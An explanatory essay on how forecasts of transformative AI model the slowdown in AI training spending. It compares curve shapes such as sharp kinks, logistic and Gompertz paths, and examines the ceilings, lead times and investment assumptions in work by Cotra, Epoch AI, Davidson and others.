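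The expected slowdown in spending also affected the shape of Cotra's 2022 forecast. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability rises by 3.75 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s. When readers called this drop surprisingly steep, Cotra answered that the spending boom was unsustainable unless it led to transformative AI. She thought that by some point in the 2040s or 2050s, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets quickly. That is less than the $100 billion by 2040 in her report.

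One reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but replied that such a sharp drop in the probabilities requires confidence that the slowdown would come right around 2040. Averaging over many possible dates would make the probabilities fall more gradually.

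## What shapes can the slowdown take?

After choosing a fast growth rate, a slow growth rate and a ceiling, a forecaster must still decide how growth moves from the fast rate to the slow one. Most published forecasts use one of four shapes or a close variant. Some shapes have a sharp corner and others bend smoothly, but the timing of the bend matters more. On some paths growth barely slows until spending is near its ceiling, while on others it slows from the first year.

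### Four formulas

The shapes are easiest to compare if we measure spending as a fraction x of the ceiling, where x₀ is the fraction today. The ceiling grows with the economy, so while spending grows fast, x grows at a rate r equal to the growth rate of spending minus that of the economy. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year and the economy grows 3%, r is ln(2.5) − ln(1.03), or 0.887 a year. Without a slowdown, the fraction after t years would be u = x₀e^(rt).

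| Shape | Formula | When growth slows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp kink | x = u until u reaches 1, then x = 1 | All at once, at the ceiling |
| Logistic share | x = u ÷ (1 − x₀ + u) | Mostly in the last factor of ten below the ceiling |
| Gompertz curve | x = x₀^(e^(−kt)), with k = r ÷ ln(1/x₀) | From the first year |
| Blend | growth rate = w × fast rate + (1 − w) × slow rate | As the weight w falls from 1 to 0 |

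The S-curve that fits Cotra's inputs is a logistic curve for spending as a share of GDP. A Gompertz curve makes the growth rate proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before spending reaches its ceiling. When spending has covered half of them, its growth rate is half what it was at the start.

In the blend, w can stand for the probability that the switch has not happened yet. The formula then gives the average growth rate across many paths, each with a sharp kink at its own date. Cotra's reader wanted this kind of averaging.

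In the next table, all four paths start at $1 billion and initially grow ×2.5 a year, with a ceiling that starts at $300 billion and grows 3% a year. The sharp kink comes after 6.4 years. The blend uses w = 2^(−(t/6.4)²), so the weight is one half at that time.

| Years from the start | Sharp kink | Logistic share | Gompertz curve | Blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $6.3 billion | $6.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $6.0 billion |
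| 4 | $39 billion | $35 billion | $16 billion | $29 billion |
| 6 | $244 billion | $145 billion | $38 billion | $99 billion |
| 8 | $380 billion | $304 billion | $73 billion | $230 billion |
| 10 | $403 billion | $387 billion | $121 billion | $387 billion |
| 15 | $467 billion | $467 billion | $269 billion | $651 billion |

The blend finishes about 40% above the ceiling because its formula doesn't include one. Its final level depends only on the growth rates and the date of the switch, so a forecaster who uses a blend should check what share of the economy it implies.

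### Why the corner hardly matters

On the logistic path, x grows at the rate r(1 − x). At a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows at 90% of the original rate, so spending in the example grows ×2.3 a year instead of ×2.5. At half the ceiling, spending still grows ×1.6 a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, describes a similar pattern in an epidemic, where cases grow exponentially until most people have caught the disease.

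The logistic path also never falls below half of the sharp-kink path with the same start, early growth and ceiling. When the kinked path reaches the ceiling, at u = 1, the logistic formula gives x = 1 ÷ (2 − x₀), slightly more than one half. Before then, the formula's denominator is smaller, so the logistic path is a larger fraction of the kinked one. Afterwards, the kinked path stays at the ceiling while the logistic path keeps rising toward it.

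A factor of two is small by the standards of these forecasts. If chips and algorithms together improve about fourfold a year, they make up that factor in half a year. Cheaper chips alone, at ×1.35 a year, would take a little over two years.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, uses a curve that lies between the sharp kink and the logistic share:

I = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

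Here S is what the largest run would cost if spending kept growing at the fast rate, L is the ceiling, and I is what the developer actually spends. I is almost equal to S when S is far below L, and it approaches L when S is far above L. In the notation used above, x = 1 − e^(−u). When spending on this path reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing at 95% of its early rate, and it never falls below 63% of the sharp-kink path. With the inputs from the table, spending in year 6 is $177 billion, between the kink's $244 billion and the logistic's $145 billion.

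The model's ceiling is far less certain than the shape of its curve. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% for the largest share of world output that could be spent on a training run, which is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion if world output is $117 trillion.

The growth rate in the model's appendix also doesn't match the one in its main text. In the main text, spending grows by 146% to 246% a year, an interval adopted in October 2023. The appendix uses a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. Its 80% interval is 34% to 91%, the one Epoch AI used before the change. Starting from a $60 million run in 2023, uninterrupted growth at the middle of the newer range would reach the median ceiling of about $165 billion in 2030. Growth at the appendix's mean rate would reach it in 2040. Someone who rebuilt the model from the appendix alone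 would get a much slower path, and replacing the curve with a sharp kink would barely change that path.

### Sharp kinks in recent forecasts

The 2025 post *Slowdown After 2028* models the slowdown as a sharp kink. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows ×3.55 a year and their cost ×2.35. A system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the author considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI has passed important capability thresholds by then. Once funding stops increasing, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about ×1.4 a year. At these rates, training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 and take another 22 years to repeat that growth.

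These costs cover building the whole system, including the data center, so they are closer to capital spending than to training spending. A commenter also disputed the slow rate, calculating growth from the supply side by multiplying expected growth in chip production (×1.3 a year) by improvements in the hardware (×1.2). At the resulting ×1.56 a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. The commenter conceded that the production figure might be too optimistic after 2035.

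*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's forecast of its own compute spending up to 2030, then assumes that growth stays at the 2029–2030 rate. It models R&D compute, not the cost of a single run. The path grows at about the historical pace until around 2028 and then slows. Straight segments connect the yearly figures, so the path has several small corners. Its final growth rate comes from one year of OpenAI's plans and is not tied to the growth of the economy.

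If spending growth slows abruptly, AI progress may slow more gradually because it takes time to respond to changes in computing growth. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency gradually settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computation for experiments, with half of the adjustment happening within months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a longer lag. If computing growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter thought, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use the computing power they already have.

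### Slowing down from the start

The Gompertz path falls much further behind than the logistic path. When the sharp-kink path reaches the ceiling, the Gompertz path has covered 63% of the orders of magnitude between today's spending and the ceiling, which in the example puts spending at about an eighth of the ceiling. The shortfall grows with the distance to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 10,000 times today's spending instead of 300 times, spending on the Gompertz path would be about a thirtieth of the ceiling at that point, while spending on the logistic path would still be half of it.

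If chips and algorithms improve fourfold a year, an eightfold shortfall causes a delay of at most a year and a half. If only cheaper chips make up for the shortfall, the delay could be as long as seven years.

A forecaster can also draw an S-curve in the logarithm of spending, which is very different from an S-curve in spending's share of the economy. The growth rate peaks when spending is halfway, in orders of magnitude, between a floor and the ceiling. If that midpoint is today, the growth rate declines from now on, but slowly at first. In the example, spending on this path is at most a factor of four lower than on the path with the sharp kink. If the midpoint is still ahead, growth would speed up before it slowed down, and the forecaster needs a reason for their choice of floor.

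The choice of shape depends on whether a distant limit already slows spending growth. A company that could borrow freely until its spending reached 1% of GDP would follow something close to the kink. But if each tenfold increase is harder to arrange than the last, growth slows long before spending reaches the limit.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues for the second view. Lead time runs from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. Epoch AI estimates that it grows by about a year with each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power, as the developer goes from renting chips to buying them, then to building data centers and eventually paying for new chip factories. Investors facing uncertain returns would rather see the results of one expansion before paying for the next, so longer lead times slow growth.

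The article puts OpenAI's stock of computing power at over $15 billion in 2025, growing about ×2.2 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, it would have one around 2035. The delay is too long to come from adding a single year for each tenfold increase, because $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 orders of magnitude. The delays have to accumulate. A simple formula reproduces the dates:

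growth in orders of magnitude a year = 0.34 ÷ (1 + N)

N is the number of orders of magnitude the stock has already grown, and 0.34 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.2, the initial yearly growth factor. Growth that used to take one year takes two after a tenfold increase and three after a hundredfold increase. The time needed to grow by N orders of magnitude is t = (N + N²/2) ÷ 0.34 years. The stock would therefore reach $1 trillion in about ten years, compared with a little over five at constant growth, and would by that point be growing only ×1.3 a year. This formula is a reconstruction. It has no ceiling, but it slows growth from the start, as the Gompertz curve does.

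The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI says lead times might lengthen by only four months for each tenfold increase, which would put the trillion-dollar cluster in 2032. It also notes that xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. The argument applies to a developer's whole stock of chips, so for another year or two a developer could keep increasing the computation in its largest training run fivefold a year by giving training a larger share of that stock.

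Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection of the world's AI computing capacity, also projects a steady slowdown. Growth falls from ×3.4 a year historically to about ×2.2 now and ×1.25 by 2031, mainly because the supply of the lithography machines that make advanced chips is limited. Capacity, measured by the power it draws, rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts five years later. A steady decline in the growth rate from ×2.2 to ×1.25 gives nearly the same result, multiplying capacity by 12.5 to reach 375 gigawatts. Constant growth at ×2.2 would give more than 1,500 gigawatts, so the slowdown leaves final capacity about three-quarters lower. The forecast covers all the world's AI chips, not the spending on any one run.

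According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), there is a significant chance that growth in computing and other inputs will slow in the near future, as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Even if each limit took effect abruptly, the overall slowdown could be gradual if they did so at different times.

### Could past data settle the shape?

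Past data can rule out some gradual slowdowns but can hardly distinguish a logistic path from a kinked one. Fattorini and colleagues found that training costs grew ×2.4 a year, with ×2.0 at the low end of their interval. A logistic path that started at ×2.4 would slow to ×2.0 only after reaching about a fifth of its ceiling, and until then the slowdown would be hard to tell from measurement error. A Gompertz path that started at the same growth rate and at one three-hundredth of its ceiling would slow to ×2.0 in less than two years, at only about 1% of the ceiling.

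Epoch AI's current figure of ×3.5 a year is therefore evidence against a Gompertz path that began several years ago with a ceiling only a few hundred times higher. It provides little evidence for or against a path that starts to slow now or one with a very high ceiling.

A slowdown is hard to date even after it has happened, and forecasters have even less evidence for dating a future one. Epoch AI estimated that growth in frontier training compute slowed sometime between October 2016 and August 2019 (80% interval), but warned that neither the date nor the growth rates were robust.

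### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

A 2022 projection by Epoch AI treats the date of the slowdown as uncertain. It projects training compute directly, without separate forecasts for spending and prices. Compute doubles about every 6 months in the fast phase and about every 20 months in the slow phase, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend of steady improvement in chips.

To choose the switch dates, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with newer data and three assumptions about hardware.

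| Scenario | Time for computation to become ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialized chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bearish | 12 years | Very few | About 8 more years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | About 3 | About 12 more years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | About 6 | About 18 more years | 0.05 |

The three scenarios imply nearly the same spending limit. In the bearish one, computation grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and prices fall by 0.08, so spending must grow by 0.52. Over eight years, that is 4.2 orders of magnitude, or about 15,000-fold. The other two scenarios also give between 4.1 and 4.2, excluding the years gained from specialized chips. The scenarios differ in how much computation the money buys, and spending reaches the limit sooner in the bearish one because chips are more expensive. The scenario weights are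 Epoch AI's best guesses.

Each scenario is a spread of dates around the figure in the table. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths, drawing a switch date from the weighted mixture each time and re-estimating both growth rates from randomly resampled data. On each path, growth is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates. With the rounded rates, this is the same as

doubling time in months = 6^w × 20^(1 − w)

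where w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0.

Epoch AI compared the simulated paths with Cotra's six biological anchors, which are different estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative model. The projected date for passing the median anchor, about 10^34.4 FLOP, is August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. The dates for the least and most demanding anchors are August 2030 and May 2072. These dates leave out algorithmic progress. Epoch AI called the results projections rather than predictions, partly because it thought Moore's law might break down, in which case doublings in the slow phase would take longer than 20 months.

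The published details don't fit together. According to the text, w equals one half at the switch point. The printed formula is

w = e^(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2(T − 2022)²))

where T is the switch date. Setting t = T gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The weight doesn't reach one half until about 18% more time has passed, so a switch nominally in 2030 is halfway complete in 2031. Replacing the formula with 2^(−((t − 2022)/(T − 2022))²) would make the weight one half at the right date. On a path with a 12-year switch, this would lower the computation in 2040 by about a factor of three.

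Growth after the switch shows a larger discrepancy. The next table compares the doubling times implied by Epoch AI's published medians with those from the printed weight formula, using doubling times of exactly 6 and 20 months as inputs.

| Period | Published median | 8-year switch | 12-year switch | 18-year switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025–2030 | 6.5 months | 7.7 months | 6.8 months | 6.4 months |
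| 2030–2040 | 9.6 months | 13.8 months | 10.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 2040–2050 | 12.7 months | 19.4 months | 16.2 months | 11.6 months |
| 2050–2060 | 12.7 months | 20.0 months | 19.4 months | 15.8 months |
| 2060–2070 | 13.4 months | 20.0 months | 20.0 months | 18.6 months |
| 2070–2080 | 14.3 months | 20.0 months | 20.0 months | 19.7 months |

In the 2050s, the published median rises from 10^35.26 to 10^38.10 FLOP, or 0.28 orders of magnitude a year. It doubles about every 13 months instead of every 20. A slow switch can't explain this, because even the 18-year switch would give slower growth after 2050. The slow rate in the simulations is an average of the 20-month rate and an estimate from models before 2010, but Epoch AI also puts the doubling time in that estimate at roughly 20 months.

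The headline date of August 2046 depends on the shape of the slowdown. The published median for 2040 is 10^32.42 FLOP, about two orders of magnitude below the median anchor. If computation then doubled every 20 months, the stated slow rate, it would pass the anchor in late 2050. If growth were still slowing as on the 12-year path, computation would pass the anchor in 2048. Even if the 2040 figure is right, the headline date is two to four years earlier than these dates.

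That figure may be too high as well. The published median rises by 6.5 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2040. The printed formula gives smaller rises, 5.0 for an 8-year switch and 6.2 for a 12-year switch, and the bearish scenario has three-quarters of the weight. The spread of dates within each scenario could explain some of the gap.

The early part of the projection has been accurate so far. The median for 2025 is 10^25.9 FLOP. If that figure applies to the start of the year, the largest run should have passed 10^26 FLOP around March 2025. The first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. But a path with no slowdown would have given almost the same date, because even the 8-year switch was five years away in 2025.

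## What decides when the switch comes?

Several limits could end the rapid growth of training budgets, and they differ in when they would take effect and how fast spending could still grow afterwards. A budget that has reached a fixed share of GDP can grow only as fast as the economy, while one limited by the supply of chips can still grow by more than 50% a year.

The table gives rough dates for each cause. Dates that depend on the cost of the largest run are based on a cost of $380 million at the start of 2025, growing ×3.5 a year.

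| Cause | When it would slow spending | Growth a year afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ceiling of 1% of GDP | 2030 (2032 if costs grow ×2.4 a year) | ×1.03 |
| A company's cash and borrowing | Late 2027 to 2030 | The company's own growth rate |
| AI revenue | By about 2032 at the latest | The growth rate of revenue |
| Investors who wait for results | Gradually, from about 2025 | ×2.5, falling to ×1.7 |
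| The end of one-off gains | 2026 to 2028 | About ×1.7 |
| A deliberate limit | Whenever someone imposes it | Whatever the limit allows |

Growth will therefore probably slow in several steps, and a forecaster who looks only at GDP is dating one of the last.

### Running out of money

Carey and Cotra set a ceiling of 1% of GDP, based on government megaprojects. Because GDP is fairly predictable, it is easy to estimate when spending will reach that ceiling. But a company can spend that much only if lenders, investors or customers provide the money.

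Cotra's reasoning about the largest technology companies in 2019 implied that one could afford to spend $15 billion to $300 billion on a final training run. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold each year, it would reach $15 billion at the end of 2027 and $300 billion in the spring of 2030. These companies are richer now, but at this growth rate, doubling what a company can afford delays the date when it reaches its limit by less than seven months.

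Revenue is harder to treat as a ceiling because it is growing quickly too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing ×4.1 a year, in its December 2025 post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. A developer whose revenue grew that fast could increase its training budget ×3.5 a year while spending a shrinking share of its revenue on training.

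Revenue can't keep growing at ×4.1 a year for long either. At that rate, it would pass 10% of today's world output in mid-2030 and reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Unless AI makes the world economy grow explosively, revenue growth has to slow before then. The forecasters give this extrapolation some weight, but they note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and that revenue trends often change. Revenue therefore gives a latest date for the switch but is a poor guide to the most likely date. Spending could also slow well before revenue does, because developers finance much of it with money that investors expect to earn back later.

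### Waiting for the last cluster to pay off

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth would slow while investors still had money to spend. The delay of the trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035 is based on this argument.

Edelman and Ho start with the risk to investors. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data center cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to fund a roughly tenfold expansion first, see what it earns, and then decide whether to fund the next one. If the returns disappoint, investors lose only what they spent on that step.

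A developer can see what a cluster earns only after building it, training a model on it and releasing the model. This takes longer for larger projects, because each increase in scale requires something slower to obtain.

The first three columns below give Edelman and Ho's estimates. The last is calculated from them, assuming that investors pay for each tenfold step only after the previous one is in use, so spending can't grow faster than tenfold per lead time.

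| Main constraint | Investment in computing power | Lead time | Fastest possible growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | No limit |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months | ×100 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | ×10 to ×3.2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | ×3.2 to ×2.2 |
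| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | ×3.2 |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | ×1.8 to ×1.6 |

Waiting barely slows growth at the scales that were typical until the early 2020s. The effect becomes significant at $10 billion to $30 billion, and OpenAI had over $15 billion in computing power in 2025. Its stock was growing ×2.2 a year, already at the low end of the growth limits in the table. At $300 billion, waiting alone would keep growth below ×2 a year, even if investors were willing to pay for more.

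The article's rule that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase is rough. Edelman and Ho later estimate eight months. In their table, the typical lead time rises from 1.5 to 4.5 years over the next two tenfold increases, from $3 billion to $300 billion, or a year and a half for each.

Edelman and Ho also consider what might keep lead times from lengthening. Investors might not need to wait for a model's release if benchmarks became better at predicting what it would earn. Developers could apply for permits before they have funding, a government could pay for everything at once, and robots might eventually speed up construction. They still expect lead times to lengthen, though perhaps by less than their estimate.

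A more basic difficulty is that the company waiting for results often isn't the one building data centers. Cloud companies can start a data center before they know which developer will use it, and a developer that rents the finished building avoids most of the lead time. This may be why the slowdown has not yet appeared in developers' budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's compute spending was tripling every year in November 2026, and Anthropic's was quadrupling. However, developers can grow faster than the industry only until they are using most of its chips.

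### Gains that come only once

Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips because developers have given them a larger share of existing chips. Edelman and Ho allowed for one or two more years of fivefold growth in training compute from this reallocation, ending between late 2026 and late 2027.

If the dollar value of OpenAI's computing power grows ×2.2 a year and price-performance improves ×1.49 a year, its computing power grows about ×3.3 a year. For training compute to grow ×5 a year, the share that goes to training has to grow about ×1.5 a year. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so the share would rise to about 15% after one year and 22% after two. It would take more than five years to reach 100%, so the limit of one or two years is a judgment about how many experiments a developer would be willing to give up.

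Longer training runs have been another source of growth, accounting for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If a third of the orders of magnitude came from longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from ×5 to ×2.9 a year once runs stopped getting longer, and growth in cost would fall from ×3.5 to about ×2. Developers could make up for this by training on more chips at once. This source overlaps with the first, because a longer run also uses a larger share of a year's computing.

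The third source is the developers' share of the world's chips. The five developers with the most chips probably had less than half of the total at the end of 2025. If they had exactly half, and their spending tripled each year while the industry's grew by a factor of 1.7, they would be using all the world's chips by early 2027. If they had only a quarter, this would happen in the spring of 2028. They would reach the real limit sooner, since some chips will always run recommender systems and other services.

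When these gains are exhausted, the largest run can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, which is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about ×2.5 a year since 2024. Dividing that by the yearly improvement in price-performance gives spending growth of about ×1.7 a year, which is also the growth rate of the large cloud companies' capital spending.

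An early slowdown of this kind would delay the later one. If growth in the cost of the largest run fell from ×3.5 to ×1.7 a year at the start of 2028, when the run would cost about $16 billion, the cost would reach the 1% ceiling of $233 billion in 2033 instead of 2030.

Developers may also choose to hold back. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

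### A second acceleration

In all these accounts, spending grows fast and then slowly. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes a path that speeds up again. Tom Davidson wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Cotra's work. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

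In Davidson's model, "wake up" is the point when companies, investors and governments recognize how much advanced AI could be worth. It happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, meaning that automating them would be profitable and take organizations less than a year. He estimates that the world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labor, so 6% of it is worth about $3 trillion. The model calculates the timing of wake-up, which depends on how quickly AI improves.

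Davidson splits the cost of the largest run into the world's spending on chips and the share of the world's computing power that goes to that run. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the assumptions for each part. The report uses continuous growth rates, which the table shows as yearly factors, so 22% becomes ×1.25.

| Period | What makes the largest run grow | Growth in its cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
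| 2022 to 2030 | Mostly a rising share of the world's computing power | About ×2.1 |
| 2030 to wake-up | More chips, at a constant share | About ×1.2 |
| After wake-up, until the share reaches 10% | A rising share and more chips | ×2.6 to ×3.7 |
| After that | More chips | ×1.25 |

The first row comes from Davidson's expectation that the cost of the largest training run would rise 400-fold, from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030. He expected the world's spending on the relevant chips to rise only fivefold over the same period. From 2030 until wake-up, training runs grow only as fast as the world's total computing power. If chip spending keeps growing at its earlier pace, spending on the largest run grows by a factor of 1.2 a year.

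The slow stretch could last for years. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2039 and all of them in 2044, so wake-up comes before 2039. If it came in 2034, the largest run would cost about $9 billion that year. Growing ×2.6 a year, the cost would exceed $150 billion in 2037, compared with $16 billion without a wake-up.

Davidson calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data." He used three comparisons to estimate how quickly the world could increase chip production if it tried as hard as it could. Revenue at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, grew 14% to 29% a year. Munitions production in the Second World War grew 20% to 45% a year. If the number of chip factories doubled in the time it takes to build one, it would grow 14% to 35% a year. He settled on 22%, which is 19 percentage points faster than an economy growing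 3%, and would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

The rate for the training share is even less certain, and the published figures disagree. In one passage, the share grows tenfold every two years after wake-up, or about ×3 a year. The summary also gives ×3 a year, but the growth rate printed beside it, 72%, corresponds to only ×2.1 a year, or tenfold in about three years. The table's range of ×2.6 to ×3.7 comes from this disagreement. Davidson could also imagine the share growing a hundredfold in one year, or taking four years to grow tenfold.

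The cap of 10% would allow, for example, a run that used 30% of the world's computing power for four months. Davidson expected that the training share could still grow 10- to 100-fold in 2030. This remaining room limits the size of the second acceleration, so scaling up early leaves less for later, and developers seem to have done that. When Davidson wrote, the largest public run had used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and he thought the share could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Three years later, Grok 4 used about 250 times as much computation. If the world's computing power had grown as he assumed, the remaining room would have shrunk to between 10- and 100-fold by 2025. AI chip production has grown faster than he assumed, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

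These rates also describe the number of chips more than the amount spent on them. Davidson thought that after wake-up the world would buy every chip it could make, so he modeled how quickly factories could produce chips and ignored the effect of scarcity on prices. If buyers bid prices up, as they did for rented chips in early 2026, spending could grow much faster than ×1.25 a year even if buyers got no more computation than he projected.

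The date of wake-up also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the hardest tasks. In the model, the gap in training compute between automating 1% and 20% of tasks, measured in orders of magnitude, is always half the gap between 20% and 100%. In the best-guess case, 20% takes 10^32 FLOP and 100% takes 10^36 (both with 2020 algorithms), so 1% takes 10^30. If a forecaster raises the requirement for 100% to 10^39 FLOP but doesn't change the 20% figure, the requirement for 1% drops to 10^28.5. The requirement for 6% drops too, so wake-up and the investment boom come earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. The date of wake-up therefore deserves less trust than the general idea that investment would respond to success.

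It's also unlikely that everyone would wake up at once. Davidson's rate for chips, combined with a doubling of price-performance every three years, implies that computing power grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year after wake-up. Sales of AI chips have been growing much faster than that since 2024. This means that investors have begun to respond to AI well before it can automate 6% of tasks, that AI chips are mostly displacing other kinds (which Davidson's model counts together with them), or probably both.

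### Who chooses the investment?

Davidson's model doesn't represent why anyone invests. Wake-up is an outcome of the model, but the growth rates before and after it are inputs, which he acknowledges are "hacky assumptions". In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, investment itself is an outcome. In each period, an imaginary social planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, in research on hardware and software, and in other capital. The planner also divides computing power between training new models and running existing ones. Its goal is to maximize the value of everyone's consumption over time.

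No switch point or spending ceiling goes into such a model. Growth slows when further investment is no longer worth the consumption it displaces. This can happen because expanding quickly is expensive. In GATE, the cost of new computing power relative to its normal price is

cost ÷ normal price = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

Here x is the computing power bought in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, a sets the size of the effect, and χ, which is above 2 in the model, sets how steeply costs rise. With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 3, buying as much as the existing stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price, and buying nine times the existing stock costs 37 times the normal price. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so part of the spending only replaces old chips.

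Larger training runs can also become less valuable. GATE assumes that AI automates a growing share of tasks as training compute rises, until it automates all of them at some threshold. Beyond that threshold, a larger run can't increase the number of tasks AI automates, though it may still make models cheaper to run. Developers would then have less reason to keep increasing training budgets, even if money and chips were plentiful.

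GATE's short-run results are hard to believe. Edelman and Ho report that the optimal investment in AI today under GATE is $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output, which they call dubious. The planner's advantages explain much of this figure. In the basic version, the planner knows how much computation full automation will take, so it can pay for huge clusters years before they earn anything. It also counts all the benefits to society, while a real developer would keep only some of them. And the planner can always go faster by spending more, though this is very expensive, whereas Edelman and Ho's investors won't fund a step until the previous one is finished.

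Two optional additions make the planner more like a real investor. In one, the planner is uncertain how much computation automation requires and revises its beliefs as results come in. According to *GATE*, this should make investment more moderate. In the other, the planner undervalues research because it ignores some of the benefits research brings to others.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* instead treats computing power as an input. The forecasters supply a path for it, including any slowdown, and the model calculates how AI progresses along that path. The model lets AI speed up its own software research but leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Computing power would therefore stay on the supplied path even if AI became enormously valuable.

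One of the forecasters corrects for this by hand. He raises the probability that superintelligence arrives within three years of the full automation of coding from the model's 43% to 60%. One of his main reasons is that the model leaves out the automation of hardware and the economy. This omission matters less for the years before AI can automate coding, when AI presumably still has little effect on chip production.

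Treating investment as an input makes errors easier to correct, though. A forecaster can compare the assumed path with actual budgets and replace it if it is wrong. In GATE, investment depends on so many assumptions about tasks, research and preferences that a forecaster who sees a wrong figure for today's spending can't tell from it which assumptions to change.

### Should a very valuable product have a ceiling?

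A ceiling on training spending makes sense if AI is a product of ordinary value, because customers will spend only so much on it and developers won't spend more than they can hope to earn back. But AI might not be an ordinary product. The slides for Davidson's framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, its economic impact attracts more investment, and the investment produces better AI. If this loop is strong enough, the ceiling rises as AI improves.

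Davidson's reasoning suggests how far the ceiling might rise. About 60% of GDP goes to wages. If AI did the work that human brains do now, the world might pay a comparable share to rent the chips it runs on. Davidson lowers this to 10% to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI is cheaper than the workers it replaces. If the largest training run used a tenth of those chips, its cost could reach 1% of world output, about four times Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Parts of Davidson's report still use 30% for all chips, which would raise the ceiling to 3%.

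While spending multiplies by 3.5 each year, raising the ceiling fourfold delays the switch by only 13 months. Growth after the switch could matter more, because spending tied to GDP would still grow fast if GDP did. In the median of Davidson's simulations, world output grows about 3% a year ten years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, about 9% five years before and about 33% two years before. Davidson thinks these rates are too high, because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use.

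So even on generous assumptions, faster economic growth raises the ceiling substantially only in the last few years before the event that most forecasters are trying to date. Before those years, 3% growth is a reasonable assumption for the economy, and the dispute is about when investors respond to AI's future value, which they could do long before it shows up in GDP. GATE's planner responds immediately and with complete confidence, while Edelman and Ho's investors wait for the returns on each step before taking the next. Davidson's investors wait until AI could do several trillion dollars' worth of work a year. Real investors seem closest to Edelman and Ho's, except that they have been willing to start the next step before the last one has paid off.

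If investors respond to success, a forecaster shouldn't draw the switch date independently of how hard transformative AI is to build. If it is easier to build than expected, early products will earn more and spending will keep growing rapidly, so transformative AI will arrive sooner through both lower requirements and higher spending. If it is harder, disappointed investors may end the rapid growth while the goal is still far away. Ignoring this connection makes a forecast too confident, with too little probability on both very early and very late arrival dates. Davidson's simulations include such a correlation, but for a different reason. He argues that if advanced AI needs less computation, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster.

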